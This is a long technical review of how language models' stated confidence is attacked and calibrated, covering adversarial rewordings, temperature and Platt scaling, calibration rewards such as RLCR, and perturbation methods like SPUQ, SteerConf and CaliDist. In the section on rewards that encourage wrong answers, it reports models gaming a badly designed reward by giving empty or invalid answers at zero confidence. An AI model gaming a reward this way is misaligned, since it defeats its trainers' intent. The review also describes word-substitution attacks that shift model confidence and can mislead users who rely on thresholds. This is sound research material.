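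The likely reason is that these defences change the prompt's wording again, and Xia and colleagues found that verbal confidence depends on wording even without an attack. A paraphrase may leave a refusal to help with something dangerous unchanged, but it can easily shift a stated confidence of 85% to 75%.

The other two defences are a filter that rejects prompts with high perplexity and LLM-Guard, which screens prompts for unsafe content. In most cases, both filters let through the majority of the prompts that had lowered the model's confidence. This is unsurprising for the perplexity filter, because natural sentences don't have high perplexity. Unlike training on the edited prompts, none of the four defences changes the model itself.

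### Searches that raise confidence

Much of this work studies attacks that lower a model's confidence rather than make it confidently wrong. Obadinma and Zhu report that their attacks left the models noticeably underconfident, which can still do harm. They give the example of a lawyer who uses a model to find relevant past cases and reads only those above a confidence threshold. By lowering the model's confidence, an attacker could make the lawyer miss cases that the model had correctly identified as relevant.

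Attacks that raise confidence in wrong answers are well established for classifiers, but there is much less evidence for them in language models. Formento and colleagues let their search continue after the answer had changed. In their printed example, a favourable film review, the score for "negative" rose from 0.13 to 0.78 after two substitutions, which changed the label, and to 0.97 after four.

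This search ends in a highly confident error, and the team says it saw the same behaviour in several examples. However, the edits in the printed example visibly damaged the review. The first edit replaced the word that expressed most of the praise, so a person reading the final version might also doubt that it was favourable.

Obadinma and Zhu did not test attacks that raise confidence, arguing that there is little room to raise it. GPT-3.5's average stated confidence on the medical questions was already between 94% and 97%, except when it rated each step. If a model states high confidence for almost everything, an attacker who wants confident errors only has to change the answer.

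They also tested GPT-3.5 on film reviews from AdvGLUE, a collection of texts that other researchers had altered to cause wrong answers, without regard to confidence. The model classified all of the original reviews correctly but only 86% to 87% of the altered ones. Its average stated confidence fell by 2 to 5 points.

Those averages imply that if GPT-3.5's confidence in its right answers didn't change, its average confidence in the new errors was roughly 56% to 76%, depending on how the team asked for it. If its confidence in the right answers also fell, its confidence in the errors was higher. So GPT-3.5 probably became less confident when it went wrong, but many of its errors could still have been above a threshold of 80%.

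In another test, Obadinma and Zhu deleted words from the questions, beginning with those that affected stated confidence most. Feng and colleagues had stopped deleting before the answer changed, but Obadinma and Zhu continued past that point. As more words were removed, the answers of Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 changed more often, but average stated confidence stayed within 15 points of its starting value, even with most of the words gone.

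## Rescaling confidence and training models to state it

The simplest defence against overconfidence leaves the model as it is and corrects its confidence afterwards. In temperature scaling, if $z_k$ is the model's raw score for option $k$ and the temperature $T$ is a positive constant, the corrected probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, but the option with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Developers choose $T$ using questions with known answers that the model did not see in training, usually by minimising the negative log-likelihood.

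Platt scaling uses two constants, $a$ and $b$. If $c$ is the original confidence and $s = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, the corrected confidence is

$$c' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as + b)}}$$

When a question has only two options, temperature scaling is the special case with $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$.

In the 100-answer example, the model was right on 48 of the 60 answers at 0.9 confidence (80%) and 24 of the 40 at 0.6 (60%). If every question had two options, their scores differ by 2.20 at a confidence of 0.9 and by 1.39 at 0.8. A temperature of 2.20 / 1.39, or about 1.59, therefore lowers the first group's confidence to 0.8, which matches its accuracy. It also lowers the second group's confidence, which already matched its accuracy. Platt scaling can fit both groups because it has a second constant.

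| Correction | First group (80% right) | Second group (60% right) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Temperature scaling, $T$ = 1.59 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Platt scaling, $a$ = 0.55, $b$ = 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

### One correction for every question

After the rewording in that example, the model was right on only 42 of the 60 answers in the first group, but its confidence was still 0.9. Both corrections turn 0.9 into 0.8, which leaves the model overconfident by 0.10. Correcting its confidence on the reworded questions would take a temperature of about 2.6. A temperature fitted to equal numbers of original and reworded questions would bring the group's confidence to 0.75, which is too low for the originals and too high for the reworded ones.

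Even the best temperature for the reworded questions can't separate the answers that the rewording made wrong from the rest. In the train example, the model answered "95" to the original question and "75" to the version with the restaurant car, both with 0.9 confidence. A temperature of 1.59 lowers both confidences to 0.80, so a user with a threshold of 0.8 acts on both answers, while a temperature of 2.6 lowers both to 0.70, so the user acts on neither.

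With more than two options, temperature scaling can slightly change how questions rank by confidence, because the result depends on all the scores. But it uses only scores the model has already produced, and separating the two answers requires new information. Some methods get this information by perturbing the question again. Jawad and Caragea adjust confidence by how stable an answer is under distractors, and *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) samples answers to several paraphrases.

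### Calibration on distorted inputs

The best-known test of how well such corrections work when the input changes predates current language models. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) fitted temperatures on ordinary data and then tested the classifiers on increasingly altered data. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. For a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, they replaced some of the categories in each record with random ones.

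The table compares uncorrected networks, temperature scaling and an ensemble, which averages the outputs of ten separately trained networks. The three figures for each method are the 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile of ECE across the altered test sets.

| Data | Method | First quartile | Median | Third quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 categories) | None | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
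| | Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| | Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 categories) | None | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| | Ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Advertisement clicks | None | 0.041 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.055 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| | Ensemble | 0.044 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

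Temperature scaling still helped on the distorted photographs, but its calibration got much worse as the distortion increased. On the advertisement data, it did worse than no correction. Calibration deteriorated for every method tested, and good calibration on ordinary data usually did not extend to the changed data.

Ensembles did best overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit. They have an advantage over a fixed temperature because separately trained networks can make different predictions on an unfamiliar input, and averaging those predictions lowers the confidence. But training even five copies of a large language model would be extremely expensive.

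The team also trained a small text classifier on posts from ten internet newsgroups and gave it posts from ten others, for which none of its labels was correct. Temperature scaling did not make the classifier noticeably less certain about these posts. None of these experiments reworded a question. They are closest to the tests with heavy typing errors, because blurring a photograph removes information. Xia and colleagues tested Platt scaling on language models with reworded instructions and found that the scaling made confidence steadier partly by making it less responsive to changes in the answer.

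### A reward for honest confidence

The other approach is to train the model to state its confidence more accurately. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to each question, software gives each answer a reward, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. For questions with checkable answers, the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

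Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right, and the model states a confidence $c$. Let $z$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model is rewarded only for correctness, $R = z$, the expected reward is $p$. This does not depend on $c$, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.60 whether the model states 0.6 or 0.95. "I don't know" gets a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing never lowers the expected reward.

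Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the stated confidence:

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

They call the method Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards, or RLCR. The squared error is the Brier score for a single answer. The expected reward is now

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The second term is zero when $c = p$ and negative otherwise, so the best policy is to state the true probability. What remains is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance:

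| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.8400 | −0.3600 | 0.3600 |
| 0.95 | 0.9975 | −0.9025 | 0.2375 |

A model that states 0.95 instead of 0.60 scores a little higher when its answer is right and much lower when it is wrong. On average, overstating lowers its score by (0.95 − 0.60)², or 0.1225.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) relates this loss to users who act on an answer only if its stated confidence is at least some threshold $t$. Such a user scores $1 - t$ for acting on a right answer, $-t$ for acting on a wrong one, and 0 for not acting. The RLCR reward is exactly twice this score averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Overstating a confidence of 0.6 as 0.95 therefore harms users with thresholds between those values, because they act on an answer that is less reliable than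 they require.

### Rewards that encourage wrong answers

The reward for correctness is necessary because, with the squared error alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it gave empty or trivial answers and correctly stated that they were wrong, so its accuracy fell to zero and its ECE was also zero.

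The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, can make a deliberately wrong answer earn more than an honest attempt. It adds $\ln c$ to the reward for a right answer and $\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, where $c$ is the stated confidence. An answer with a 60% chance of being right and an honestly stated confidence has an expected reward of 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer at confidence 0 earns 0. The deliberately wrong answer is therefore better than any honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

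The team confirmed this in a small guessing game, in which the model saw at most five draws and then predicted which of five options would come up next. The model trained with the logarithmic reward nearly always gave an invalid answer at confidence 0, whereas the one trained with the squared error gave valid guesses and was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. On ordinary factual questions, the logarithmic reward did not cause this collapse and did only slightly worse than the squared error.

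### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B in two separate runs, one on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs, and the other on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. After answering, the model wrote an analysis of what might be wrong with its answer and then stated its confidence in the answer.

In the table, "familiar" means new questions of the kind used in training, and "unfamiliar" is an average over five or six other datasets. The separate classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

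| Training data | Method | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| | Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| | Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Base model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
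| | Correctness reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| | Correctness reward, separate classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy on familiar questions and greatly improved calibration. Most of the calibration gain came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Asking the model trained for correctness to write an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

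Calibration only partly transferred to unfamiliar questions. An average ECE of 0.21 is much better than 0.46 but still poor. The HotpotQA-trained model's results on the individual datasets show how this average arises.

| Unfamiliar dataset | RLCR accuracy | ECE, correctness reward | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
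| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

RLCR was best calibrated on TriviaQA, where its accuracy was close to the 62.1% it reached on HotpotQA, and worst calibrated on the hardest and easiest datasets. Its ECE of 0.34 on SimpleQA must come mainly from overconfidence, since its accuracy there was 12%, and its ECE of 0.30 on CommonsenseQA must come mainly from underconfidence, since its accuracy there was 91%. The model's confidence apparently adjusted to the difficulty of a new dataset, but not nearly enough.

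A further run on mathematics began with 500 examples that included uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek R1. It lowered ECE on unfamiliar questions to 0.18, but accuracy on them fell to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a short instruction to the prompt not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

RLCR also reduced calibration error in two other models. OLMo-2-7B, trained on HotpotQA, had an ECE of 0.09 on familiar questions with RLCR, compared with 0.38 with the correctness reward. The improvement was much smaller for the newer Qwen3-8B, which had an ECE of 0.23 with RLCR, compared with 0.36.

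### When the model never states a low confidence

Results from 2026 suggest why the reward sometimes has little effect. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B answered mathematics problems ten times each. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5, and even wrong answers had high confidence.

Reinforcement learning can only reward values that the model actually states. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability of stating the $i$-th confidence value, $u_i$ its expected reward, and $J$ the average reward. The strength with which training pushes that value up or down is

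$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $\eta_i$ is the model's raw score for the value. Suppose a confidence of 0.3 would earn 0.5 more than average on a hard question. If the model states it half the time, the push is 0.25, but if it states it 1% of the time, the push is only 0.005. In 32 sampled answers, a value with a 1% chance doesn't appear at all about 73% of the time.

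Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics lowered ECE but didn't raise AUROC, so the model was less overconfident on average but no better at picking out its wrong answers. Its accuracy fell by 39.1% from an easier mathematics test to a harder one, while its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a more complete failure. When Qwen3-14B was trained on general-knowledge questions with an RLCR-style reward, its average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 training steps, while its accuracy varied from 69% to 81%. The settings were only lightly tuned, so the reward might still work on that model.

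Damani and colleagues did see AUROC rise on Qwen3-8B compared with the correctness reward, from 0.53 to 0.58 on HotpotQA and from 0.62 to 0.71 on unfamiliar questions. The training data may explain the difference, because two thirds of their HotpotQA training questions had important evidence missing. This gave the model an obvious reason to state low confidence sometimes, so there were some low values for training to reward.

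*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* proposes a more general remedy called CalibSFT. Before reinforcement learning, the model is trained on its own responses with corrected confidences. The target confidence for each response is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a problem in 30 of 50 attempts, its right responses get a target of (0.6 + 1) / 2 = 0.8 and its wrong ones get (0.6 + 0) / 2 = 0.3. Over the 50 attempts, these targets average 0.6, the same as the success rate.

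The training set has the same number of examples for each target confidence, so low values are as common as high ones. The model learns to copy reasoning only from correct responses. On 16 benchmarks, this first stage improved calibration and ranking for RLCR and four related methods, while accuracy stayed about the same.

Supervised examples can also work without reinforcement learning. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, training on them brought the same Qwen3-14B model to an ECE of 0.031 on familiar questions. But *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a negative result from its planned experiment on the small model Gemma 3 4B. The training targets ranged from 5% to 95%, depending on how many of ten answers were right. The plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training on wrong content. This also removed most of the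 questions on which the model should state low confidence, which may have contributed to the failure.

### Changed inputs

To do well on a new dataset, a model needs a sensible average confidence and some ability to rank its answers by how likely they are to be correct. But when a harmful distractor is added to a question the model would otherwise have answered correctly, its confidence has to fall on that question.

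*Beyond Binary Rewards* has the closest test of a reward-trained model. Damani and colleagues removed none, one or both of the two relevant paragraphs from HotpotQA questions. The table compares questions missing one or both paragraphs with questions that kept both.

| Questions | RLCR accuracy | ECE, correctness reward | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both relevant paragraphs present | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
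| None, one or both removed | 44.4% | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

From these figures, RLCR's average confidence must have been at least five points lower on the second set. In one example, the passages never gave the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, a Lithuanian-born Frenchman. The RLCR model answered "French" with confidence 0.4, because the passages mentioned his French and Italian films. The base model answered "Italian" with confidence 0.8.

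This is good evidence that a model can learn to lower its confidence when information is missing. However, its training questions had paragraphs removed in the same way as the test questions, so the result doesn't show how it would respond to a kind of change it wasn't trained on. Every question in training and testing also came with irrelevant paragraphs, so there is no comparison with and without them.

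No one appears to have published a test of whether a model trained with this kind of reward lowers its confidence when a paraphrase, a typing error or an added distractor makes its answer wrong. The 2026 work covers more datasets and models but doesn't answer that question. *RL-ARC* (2026), for instance, adds the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning to the reward. That might help if the model expresses doubt as it works, but a distractor that it treats as a normal part of the problem may not lead it to express any.

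### A typical confidence for each type of question

A model could reduce its average error by learning how often it is right on each type of question and stating that rate as its confidence, such as 0.9 for short arithmetic and 0.2 for obscure facts. It would then give "75" and "95" the same confidence, like the estimator in the simulation by Xia and colleagues that used only a question's difficulty.

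The RLCR reward is higher when a model assesses each question individually, but stating the typical accuracy for that type of question already achieves much of the possible improvement. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions of some type and a 30% chance on the other half. Its average reward is 0.2375 if it states 0.95 for every question, and 0.36 if it states the typical 0.60. Stating 0.90 for the first half and 0.30 for the second raises the average to 0.45. Stating 0.60 throughout therefore achieves 58% of the possible improvement over stating 0.95.

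One comparison model in *Beyond Binary Rewards* looks much like this. The team first trained it for correctness and then rewarded only its analysis and confidence. On HotpotQA, its ECE was 0.08 but its AUROC was 0.53, so it had learned roughly how often it was right but could barely tell which answers were right. RLCR reached an AUROC of 0.69 on the same questions, so it learned more than its average accuracy. But it was underconfident on easy datasets and overconfident on hard ones, which suggests that it kept some of the typical confidence from its training data.

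To examine what such training teaches, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models, with 3 to about 14 billion parameters, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They tested the models on topics not used in training. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy rose to 0.73, from 0.04 for the untrained models' verbal confidence.

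On science and medical questions, though, the predictions mostly followed consistency, meaning how strongly a model concentrates its probability on one option, whether or not that option is right. For a question with $M$ options,

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

where $H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities. If a model gives 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of three others, its accuracy on the question is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88.

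For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the trained confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was far too high on many questions where the model kept choosing the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test topics were closer to the training topics, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99.

This is worse for confident errors than the average correlation suggests. A trained confidence that follows consistency would be high on most of the confident errors that Huang and colleagues found, because the tuned models repeated the same wrong name in every further sample. It would help more with changes like the pseudo-words if they make a model's answers vary between samples than if they lead it to the same wrong answer every time.

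Yax and colleagues had the models predict their accuracy before answering, so the models had no answer to check. That may matter less for facts than for mathematics. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared verbal confidence before and after answering and found that it was generally modestly better afterwards. The improvement was largest on mathematics, where working through a problem can reveal a difficulty that isn't obvious from the question.

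There is also direct evidence that a trained model's stated confidence depends on the answer it gave. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence, accuracy was higher than with an ordinary majority vote. The weights would have made no difference if the model had stated the same confidence for every answer to a question. Its confidence also varied more between different solutions to a question than between repeated analyses of the same solution. But on unfamiliar questions, the confidences it gave to contradictory answers often added up to more than 1, so it was still overconfident in whichever answer it had just given.

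*CALIBER* (2026) describes a model trained to state its confidence before and after reasoning. On every dataset, the change between the two was substantially more positive when the answer was right than when it was wrong. The model could produce the first confidence by stating a value typical for the question, but that would not explain this difference.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compares attempts at equally difficult questions, so difficulty can't help to separate right from wrong. A confidence estimate drawn from a model's earlier attempts still ranked right attempts above wrong ones at a rate well above chance. Its advantage over verbal confidence shrank from 0.08 to 0.05 AUROC, so some of the original advantage came from recognising hard questions. The method based on earlier attempts doesn't use a scoring-rule reward, but the same comparison would work for models trained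 with one, using original and reworded versions of each question instead of questions of equal difficulty.

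## Perturbing the input to estimate confidence

Suppose a model states 90% confidence both in "95" for the original train question and in "75" for the version with the restaurant car. Rescaling would leave the two confidences equal, but one answer may be easier to change. One can test this by asking the model each question several more times with small alterations and counting how often the answer stays the same. If wrong answers change more readily than right ones, the count helps distinguish them when the stated confidence doesn't.

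Jawad and Caragea added misleading text to questions and measured how often it changed each answer. Answers that rarely changed often had an accuracy above 80% to 90% on the unaltered question, and accuracy dropped sharply as answers changed more often. This association is enough to estimate confidence, whatever its cause.

Suggestibility is one plausible reason for the association. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin hypothesize that a model with little information about a claim relies on whatever the prompt contains about it. Consistent with this, they found that models were more suggestible about claims on which their accuracy was lower.

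Methods differ in how they alter the prompt. *SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) mainly rewords the question. *SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) varies an instruction about how cautious the model should be. CaliDist (Jawad and Caragea) adds claims that support other answers. The table uses the train question to compare these methods with repeated sampling.

| Method | What changes between runs | Example |
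|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Only the random choice of tokens | The same question five times |
| SPUQ | The wording | "How many minutes does a train take if it leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 16:15?" |
| SteerConf | The instruction about caution | "Be very cautious when you state your confidence." |
| CaliDist | A claim for another answer | "An expert says that the answer is 75." |

### Rewording the question

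Gao and colleagues explain the weakness of repeated sampling with a distinction from statistics. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the outcome itself, such as the many acceptable ways to word an answer, while epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model doesn't know. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes repeated sampling as mainly measuring aleatoric uncertainty, and perturbation as adding information about epistemic uncertainty. The two overlap, since a model that lacks a fact may also guess differently on each run. But a confidently wrong model tends to give the same answer when it gets the same prompt again.

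In one example, Gao and colleagues asked GPT-3 whether Jay-Z will reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar. The correct answer is yes, because Jay-Z is older, but GPT-3 answered "no" with a token probability of 92%. They then tried four paraphrases of the question.

| Change in wording | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Asked as "is it likely" | Yes | 83% |
| "Hit" instead of "reach" | No | 97% |
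| Kendrick Lamar named first | Yes | 94% |
| Asked as "is it possible" | No | 95% |

If $y_0$ is the original answer and $y_1, \dots, y_k$ are the answers to $k$ altered prompts, the confidence in $y_0$ is

$$c = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, s(y_0, y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

where $s$ measures how similar two answers are, and the weight $w_i$ is the similarity between the altered prompt and the original. The weights limit the damage from a bad paraphrase. For yes-or-no answers, $s$ is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. With equal weights, two matches out of four give a confidence of 0.50 in the wrong "no".

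SPUQ can also average the confidence of the individual answers instead of comparing the answers. That would not have helped in this example, because the paraphrases changed GPT-3's answers but not its average confidence. The five probabilities average 92%, the same as the probability GPT-3 gave its original wrong answer.

Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two versions of Google's PaLM 2, all from 2022 and 2023. On four sets of questions, SPUQ cut ECE by about half on average compared with the other methods. For summaries of news articles, ChatGPT's ECE was 0.41 with ordinary sampling and 0.21 with SPUQ. The benefit levelled off at about five altered prompts.

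Rewording doesn't account for all of this, because SPUQ also changes the sampling temperature (how randomly the model chooses tokens), and higher temperatures tended to improve calibration too. The team picked the best combination for each model and dataset using 30 questions, and the chosen temperature was above the original one in every GPT-4 example printed in the paper. The comparison with ordinary sampling therefore reflects both the rewording and the change in temperature. Within SPUQ, paraphrasing gave the lowest ECE in more than half of the cases, ahead of adding stray punctuation or changing the system message.

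### Changing the instruction about caution

SteerConf leaves the question alone. The model answers it five times, under instructions that range from "very cautious" to "very confident", and states a confidence each time. Let $\mu_c$ be the average of the five confidences, $\sigma_c$ their standard deviation, and $\kappa_{\text{ans}}$ the share of runs that gave the most common answer. The combined confidence is

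$$c = \mu_c \cdot \kappa_{\text{ans}} \cdot \kappa_{\text{conf}}, \qquad \kappa_{\text{conf}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sigma_c/\mu_c}$$

Suppose the five confidences are 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, and four of the five answers agree. The average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.18, so $\kappa_{\text{conf}}$ is 0.82. The combined confidence is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.82, or 0.52. If all five answers had agreed, it would have been 0.66.

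The formula treats steady confidence under different instructions as a sign of knowledge, but it could equally mean that the model ignores the instructions. The "very cautious" prompt tells the model to give most of its answers low confidence, so a model that follows it will have a large spread even on questions it can answer easily. A model that always states 0.95 has no spread, and if its answer also stays the same, its combined confidence is still 0.95.

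SteerConf can also attach its score to the wrong answer. The method returns one of the five answers, chosen by where $c$ falls between the lowest and highest stated confidence. In the example above, it returns the answer to the prompt without an instruction about caution, even if the other four answers differ from it.

Zhou and colleagues compared SteerConf with repeated sampling and with an earlier method that uses misleading hints, using five runs for each. The table gives averages over five question sets, which the models answered after reasoning step by step.

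| Method | ECE, GPT-3.5 | AUROC, GPT-3.5 | ECE, Llama 3 70B | AUROC, Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one run | 0.250 | 0.564 | 0.122 | 0.565 |
| Same prompt repeated | 0.187 | 0.730 | 0.139 | 0.652 |
| Misleading hints | 0.173 | 0.696 | 0.135 | 0.703 |
| SteerConf | 0.117 | 0.754 | 0.075 | 0.745 |

All three methods that use several runs were much better than a single stated confidence at ranking right answers above wrong ones. SteerConf was best on average, but on school arithmetic, repeating the same prompt gave GPT-3.5 an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.86 for SteerConf, perhaps because calculation errors vary from run to run even when the prompt stays the same.

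The paper gives two different ECEs for GPT-3.5's ordinary stated confidence on school arithmetic, 0.10 in one table and 0.20 in another, but the same SteerConf result in both. The methods may not have been compared on the same runs, so the ECE figures for GPT-3.5 need some caution.

### CaliDist step by step

CaliDist works on questions with a fixed set of possible answers. The model first answers the original question with $\hat y$ and confidence $p$, which can be a token probability or a number the model states. Software then writes $m$ misleading additions for each option the model did not choose. With $C$ options, that makes $k = (C-1)m$ altered prompts.

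The additions come in three styles. The first is a claim that another answer is correct, such as "Wikipedia claims the answer is" followed by a wrong option. The second is a question about whether the answer could be that option. The third is a misleading cue inside the material, such as "This sentence contradicts the premise" attached to a sentence whose relation to another the model has to judge. Jawad and Caragea call all of these distractors, but they are misleading claims rather than irrelevant text because they suggest answers.

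The model answers each altered prompt, giving an answer $\tilde y_j$ with confidence $p'_j$. Prediction instability is the sum of the confidences of the answers that changed, divided by the number of altered prompts:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}[\tilde y_j \neq \hat y]\; p'_j$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the answer changed and 0 if it did not. The confidence shift is the gap between the original confidence and the average confidence under distraction:

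$$\delta = \Bigl|\, p - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p'_j \Bigr|$$

A raw reliability score combines the two:

$$\lambda_{\text{raw}} = \frac{1 - \mu}{\delta + \epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is tiny, for example $10^{-10}$, and only prevents division by zero.

For example, suppose a model answers a five-option question with confidence 0.95 and is then given one distractor for each of the four options it did not choose. Two distractors change the answer, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 in the new answers. The other two leave the answer the same, each with confidence 0.9. Prediction instability is (0.9 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.425. The average confidence under distraction is 0.875, so the shift is 0.075 and the raw score is (1 − 0.425) / 0.075, or about 7.7. If no distractor had changed the answer and the shift had been only 0.01, the raw score would have been 100.

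CaliDist then rescales the raw scores so that the lowest on a held-out set of 200 questions becomes 0 and the highest becomes 10. Scores outside that range on new questions count as 0 or 10. The final confidence is the original one multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1:

$$p_{\text{final}} = \frac{p}{1 + e^{-\beta(\lambda - \alpha)}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the rescaled score. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are those that give the lowest Brier score on the same 200 questions, so the method needs their correct answers. It never changes the model's answer, only the confidence.

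Jawad and Caragea illustrate the formula with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. If raw scores on the held-out questions fall between 0 and 100, the unstable answer has a rescaled score of 0.77 and a final confidence of 0.21. The stable answer has a rescaled score of 10 and keeps its confidence of 0.95.

### Flips without a change in confidence

The ratio goes wrong when the answers change but the confidence doesn't. Suppose all four distractors change the answer, and each new answer has the same 0.95 confidence as the original. Instability is then 0.95, which should be a clear warning, but the shift is zero.

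| Case | Answers changed | $\mu$ | $\delta$ | Raw score | Rescaled score | Final confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly unstable | 2 of 4 | 0.425 | 0.075 | 7.7 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Stable | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0.01 | 100 | 10 | 0.95 |
| Fully unstable, same confidence | 4 of 4 | 0.95 | 0 | 500,000,000 | 10 | 0.95 |

The least stable answer in the table gets the same confidence as the stable one. Capping the score at 10 makes it manageable but doesn't correct it, because the most reliable answers also score 10.

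Jawad and Caragea write that the score falls to zero as instability approaches 1, whatever happens to the confidence. This is true only if the shift in confidence isn't close to zero. In their example of an overconfident and unstable model, instability is 0.95 and confidence moves from 0.90 to 0.95. The raw score is about 1 because confidence shifts by 0.05, and it would be enormous if the shift were close to zero. They don't discuss this case.

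A separate problem arises when one of the 200 held-out questions has an unchanged answer and zero shift. Its raw score is ten billion, which becomes the top of the scale. Raw scores of 7.7 and 100 then both shrink to less than a millionth, so those two answers get practically the same correction.

This is most likely with stated confidence, since models tend to repeat a few round numbers. It may explain an odd result for Gemini 2.0 Flash's stated confidence on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. All three styles of distractor left ECE at 0.226 and the Brier score at 0.138, the same as with no correction. Entering instability and the confidence shift into the fitted curve separately, instead of dividing one by the other, would avoid both problems.

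### Results and baselines

Jawad and Caragea tested six models on seven classification datasets, using 1,000 questions from each. The datasets cover relations between sentences, paraphrase detection, topic labels, everyday reasoning and multiple-choice algebra. They tested the two commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on only three of the seven datasets.

Jawad and Caragea report that average ECE improved from 0.23 to 0.07. The table shows the results for token probabilities, with distractors that assert another answer. "Resampling" is the share of 15 runs that gave the most common answer.

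| Model | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, resampling | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CaliDist | Brier, temperature scaling | Brier, CaliDist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.152 | 0.187 | 0.074 | 0.044 | 0.182 | 0.180 |
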